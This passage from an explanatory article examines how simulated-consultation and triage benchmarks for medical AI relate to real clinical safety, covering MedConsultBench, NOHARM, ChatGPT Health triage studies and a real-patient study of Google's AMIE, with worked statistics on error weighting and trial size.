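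If more cases are available, running new ones reduces the uncertainty in the average more than repeating old ones does. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, the standard error of an accuracy score from 1,500 consultations is 1.3 points if each consultation has a different patient, and 1.8 points if 375 patients are seen four times each. A sensible plan is to run most cases once and a random subset, perhaps 100, ten times each. Each repeat should include a new conversation as well as a new note, because both can change between runs.

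## What the scores say about clinical safety

Clinical safety concerns how likely a system is to harm patients when people use it, and how severely. A benchmark of simulated consultations can't measure this directly because simulated patients can't be harmed. A good score is evidence of safety only if several further assumptions hold.

### From a score to a patient

The argument from a high score to a safe system has four premises:

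1. The score measures the skill in its name.
2. That skill prevents harm.
3. The simulated cases resemble the patients who will use the system.
4. Doctors and patients act on the output as the benchmark assumes.

The doctor model correctly diagnosed Ruth Adler's pulmonary embolism, but its questions didn't cover her medicines. She takes hormone tablets, which can raise the risk of clots, so a doctor would want to review them. The omission does no harm if a hospital pharmacist asks about the tablets on admission, but otherwise she may keep taking them, and the diagnostic accuracy score is the same in both cases.

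One way to write the expected harm to a patient is

$$H = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - c_i)\,s_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the system makes error $i$, $c_i$ is the chance that someone catches it in time, and $s_i$ is the severity of the harm if nobody does. A benchmark can estimate $p_i$ for its own cases and doctors can judge $s_i$, but $c_i$ depends on the people around the system. Suppose one model makes a dangerous error in 4% of cases and doctors catch 90% of these errors. Another does so in only 1% of cases, but its errors look so plausible that doctors catch just 20%. The more accurate model then harms 0.8% of patients and the less accurate one 0.4%.

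The table applies the first two premises to each kind of metric.

| Metric | Does the score measure the skill? | Does the skill prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Yes, with a sound matching rule | Partly. The advice can still be wrong, and some misdiagnoses are much more dangerous than others |
| History-taking scores | Yes if they count the facts obtained, less so if a judge marks the style | Often, because safe treatment can depend on one fact, such as an allergy |
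| Medication checks | Yes, if the reference list suits the setting | Yes, more directly than any other skill here |
| Note rubrics | Partly. An invented fact can raise the score | Partly. The next clinician needs a complete note, but a wrong diagnosis may cost few points |
| Fact checks of the note | Yes, if the evaluator agrees with physicians | It depends on the fact, which is why some researchers grade note errors by possible harm |
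| chrF++ | No. It measures shared wording | No. A tenfold overdose barely lowers the score |
| Readability formulas | Partly. They measure the length of words and sentences | Only if the advice is right |

These metrics use only the benchmark's own cases and outputs, so they don't support the other two premises. In the Oxford study, real users did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone, which is a good reason not to assume either premise.

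### A correct diagnosis from an unsafe consultation

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what else happens in consultations that end with the right diagnosis. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Meituan, covers the history, the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the patient's follow-up questions. Of its 22 metrics, 12 count towards an overall score and the other 10 help to locate failures.

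The researchers extracted small facts, such as "fever for 3 days", from 35,792 real online consultations in 17 departments. For each diagnosis, they compiled up to 12 essential facts from past cases and guidelines, and clinicians pruned the lists. The simulated patient reveals a fact only when the doctor model asks the matching type of question.

Across 19 models, many consultations with a correct diagnosis had an incomplete history, badly ordered questions or a flawed prescription. Every model generally did worst on the follow-up questions. A typical one is whether a medicine is suitable for the patient, and the model may have to revise its plan without breaking another restriction.

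A program checks prescriptions against rules on contraindications, drug interactions, doses and conflicts with the patient's profile. Suppose Adler's doctor model also prescribed amoxicillin for a suspected chest infection. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the program should flag the conflict with her allergy, but the diagnosis would still count as correct.

The benchmark's measure of a complete history is less suitable for judging safety, because it also rewards speed:

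$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{essential facts obtained}}{\text{all essential facts}} \times \frac{T_{\max}}{T_{\text{dx}}}$$

$T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns and $T_{\text{dx}}$ is the turn at which the model gives its diagnosis. A model that obtains all 12 facts in ten turns gets the same score as one that obtains six in five turns, even though the six missing facts might include an allergy. Reporting coverage and speed separately would avoid this problem.

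### How often the advice could do severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated the potential harm of each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out one the patient needs.

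In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that a cautious second attempt was reasonable, with preventive drugs and a slower infusion. In the benchmark's example, Gemini's answer is the weaker one, and GPT-5.5's contained no errors.

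The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The best made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in 22%. A control that only offered reassurance made one in about 29%. By that measure, every model was better than no advice. But the two weakest models, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 severe errors in the 100 cases, concentrated in fewer patients than the control's 29.

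A revised version from mid-2026 covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The rate of potentially severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The rate for doing nothing is higher than it was half a year earlier, so the scoring must have changed, and the fall in the best system's rate from 9% to 2.9% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

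Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the first version and more than 80% in the revision. Major omissions also outnumbered major unsupported statements among the harm-graded errors in GPT-4's notes. But omissions made up 64% even for a control that chose actions at random, so much of the benchmark's imbalance comes from how it is built. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the advice only implies it.

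Scores on other benchmarks were a limited guide to safety. In the first version, safety correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, which uses difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounts for only about 40% of the differences in safety between models. The correlation with MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues didn't compare their results with scores from any simulated consultation, so it is still unclear how well such scores predict harmful advice.

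The revision also tested whether doctors use good advice when they get it. In April 2026, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but many physicians hardly used the assistant, and they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Plans that included all of those suggestions would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's. A benchmark that scores only the model's answer would therefore have overestimated how much good advice reached the plans. Wu and colleagues also warn that doctors may accept errors more readily from a system that is usually right.

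All these figures describe potential harm. No patient received the advice, and the cases were puzzling questions from outpatient care, so a rate of 9% doesn't mean a model would severely harm 9% of patients.

### Two models with the same accuracy

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A triage model can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm. Accuracy gives these errors equal weight, even though a missed emergency may lead to a death and a false alarm mostly wastes time and money.

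Suppose 1,000 patients consult two models, and 50 of them need an emergency department.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 2 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 48 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Patients sent to emergency who need it | 48 of 96 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Models A and B both assess 950 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but model B misses 20 times as many emergencies as model A. The share of emergency referrals that are justified is the same for both models. A third model that advised every patient to stay at home would also have an accuracy of 95%.

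The problem is less severe when a test contains more emergencies. If half the cases were emergencies and each model kept the same error rates, model A's accuracy would be 95.5% and model B's 59.5%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11% on 50 cases, 25 of them emergencies. Sending everyone to the emergency department would have been 50% accurate on those cases, compared with 5% for the 1,000 patients above. Reports of triage accuracy should therefore include the mix of cases and both error rates.

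### Missed emergencies and false alarms in 2026

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems and has the newest models of the three studies.

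| Models | Urgent cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) | 83 of 128 (65%) |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases | 23 of 415 (5.5%) | 763 of 1,259 (61%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, breathing problems | 8 of 50 (16%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |
| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 11 of 50 (22%) | 11 of 150 (7%) |

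The urgent cases are emergencies in the first two rows and high-risk scenarios in the others. A false alarm is any recommendation more urgent than the reference. The false alarms in the last column are among non-urgent cases in the first row, all non-emergencies in the second, and all responses in the rest, so they aren't comparable between studies.

The false alarms were often mild. ChatGPT Health mostly recommended a scheduled doctor's visit to people who could have stayed at home, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. All 23 psychiatric misses were also off by one level of urgency. The chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, often because the patient had no active suicidal intent. It reported high confidence every time, so referring only low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of these misses.

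ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate should be read with caution because the 64 responses cover only two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each emergency appeared in 16 versions with test results and 16 without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Some of the asthma answers noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

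In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to have trouble when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. Two scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss emergencies in general.

The tool also showed its crisis message for suicidal patients inconsistently. When a 27-year-old man mentioned thoughts of taking pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

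### When the answer format causes the miss

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), without being able to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this format affected the result. They gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

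| Question | Answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 17% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One letter | 21% |

In every free-text answer counted as a miss, the advice was to see a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as C (care within 24 to 48 hours). Many answers also included advice to go to the emergency department if another sign was present. A telephone nurse would ask about that sign before deciding, but this test ended after one answer.

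An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. Given the team's own description of an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 did so in 4 runs when choosing a letter and in 25 when answering freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The answer format can therefore make a model's skill look worse or better than it is, depending on the model and the case.

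This makes the 52% a weaker measure of ability, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. Telling someone with failing breathing to see a doctor the same day may also be too slow, whichever letter the judges give that advice.

The reference answers are uncertain too. When 50 clinicians rated Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric cases, pairs of them chose the same urgency level only 63% of the time. In both that study and the one by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message. A doctor model in a consultation would also have to find those facts, which could raise the number of misses.

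### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, people with an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

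A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, significant distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No physician stopped a chat for any of these reasons. Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment.

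The physicians did speak up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected the date of an operation. These figures come from the March 2026 preprint. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, Google, 2026) announced in October that a peer-reviewed version had appeared in The Lancet. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement, so a chat that was not stopped could still contain errors.

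Zero stops also doesn't mean zero risk. The highest stop rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with 98 chats and no stops solves

$$(1-p)^{98} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/98} \approx 3.0\%$$

If the true rate were 3%, a run of 98 chats without a stop would still happen about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, 3% of which would be about 44. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 chats without a stop.

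The 3% applies only to patients like those in the study. The clinic's staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues say that no one has yet studied whether AMIE can direct a real emergency patient to the right place. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, and all of them had an appointment with a doctor who could correct AMIE's suggestions.

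The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without AMIE. Physicians compared AMIE's plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and read the health record, and they could also read AMIE's chat.

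AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top-ranked diagnosis matched in 56%. The final diagnosis came from the patient's record eight weeks later, which is a better reference than a case file. But for about half the patients, no test had confirmed that diagnosis.

The study also provides some evidence on whether actors can stand in for patients. Clinicians rated AMIE's conversations higher than in earlier studies with actors, although the model was newer. Real patients gave lower ratings than actors had, and fewer than half felt AMIE would keep their information confidential. A patient who doesn't trust the system may withhold things that an actor following a script would mention.

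### What a trial would need to count

A direct test of safety would randomly assign patients to care with or without the system and then count harms, such as late diagnoses of serious illness, drug reactions, unplanned hospital admissions and deaths. Such events are rare, so the trial has to be large. To detect a rise in serious harm from 1% to 2% of patients with 80% power, each group needs about

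$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98\big)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

patients. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, each group needs about 23,500. A study of 98 patients can show that a clinic is able to run the system and that patients will use it, but it can't settle a question about rare harms.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports evidence closer to patient outcomes than the benchmarks do. The tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were and 8% to 29% as more urgent. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage, which is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers followed patients long enough to find one. In one study, 11% of assessments were not urgent enough, but none of those involved life-threatening symptoms.

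Whether patients follow the advice also matters. In another study in the review, 53% of patients whom the tool told to seek emergency care made no emergency visit within 48 hours. For some, the advice may have been a false alarm. Others may have needed care and not gone, yet a benchmark would score the tool's advice to them as correct.

Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls real-world triage the litmus test for diagnostic AI that patients use themselves, and thinks human clinicians still do it better. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do. Wu and colleagues think automated safety audits could become a standard part of regulatory clearance. Both are researchers' proposals, and a regulator that adopted them would still have to decide which harms a simulation can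 rule out and which need a trial.

### What simulation does well

Emergencies are hard to study in ordinary clinics because they are rare there. If 1% of patients had one, a study of 98 patients would have about a 37% chance of including none. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested each of 15 chatbots on 28 different psychiatric emergencies. At the same 1% rate, a clinic would need to see about 2,800 patients to encounter 28 emergencies, and it could hardly let a chatbot handle them alone.

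Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of adding remarks from friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, with more of the shifts towards less urgent care. Developers can use a result like this to fix the system and then retest it on the same cases.

The calculation for the Boston study also applies to simulated emergencies. A model that misses none of 28 emergencies could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a miss, and these should all be different cases rather than rewordings of a few.

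A low score can also rule a system out. Simulated patients are usually easier to interview than real ones, so a doctor model that misses heart attacks with them is unlikely to do better with a frightened patient who leaves things out. A high score doesn't show that a system is safe, because real patients can add difficulties that the test didn't include.

Before rejecting a system, evaluators should check whether the test caused the failure, as the letter format did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the asthma attack case. They could repeat the failed cases in the format patients will use and have a physician read the answers, which would take a few hours.
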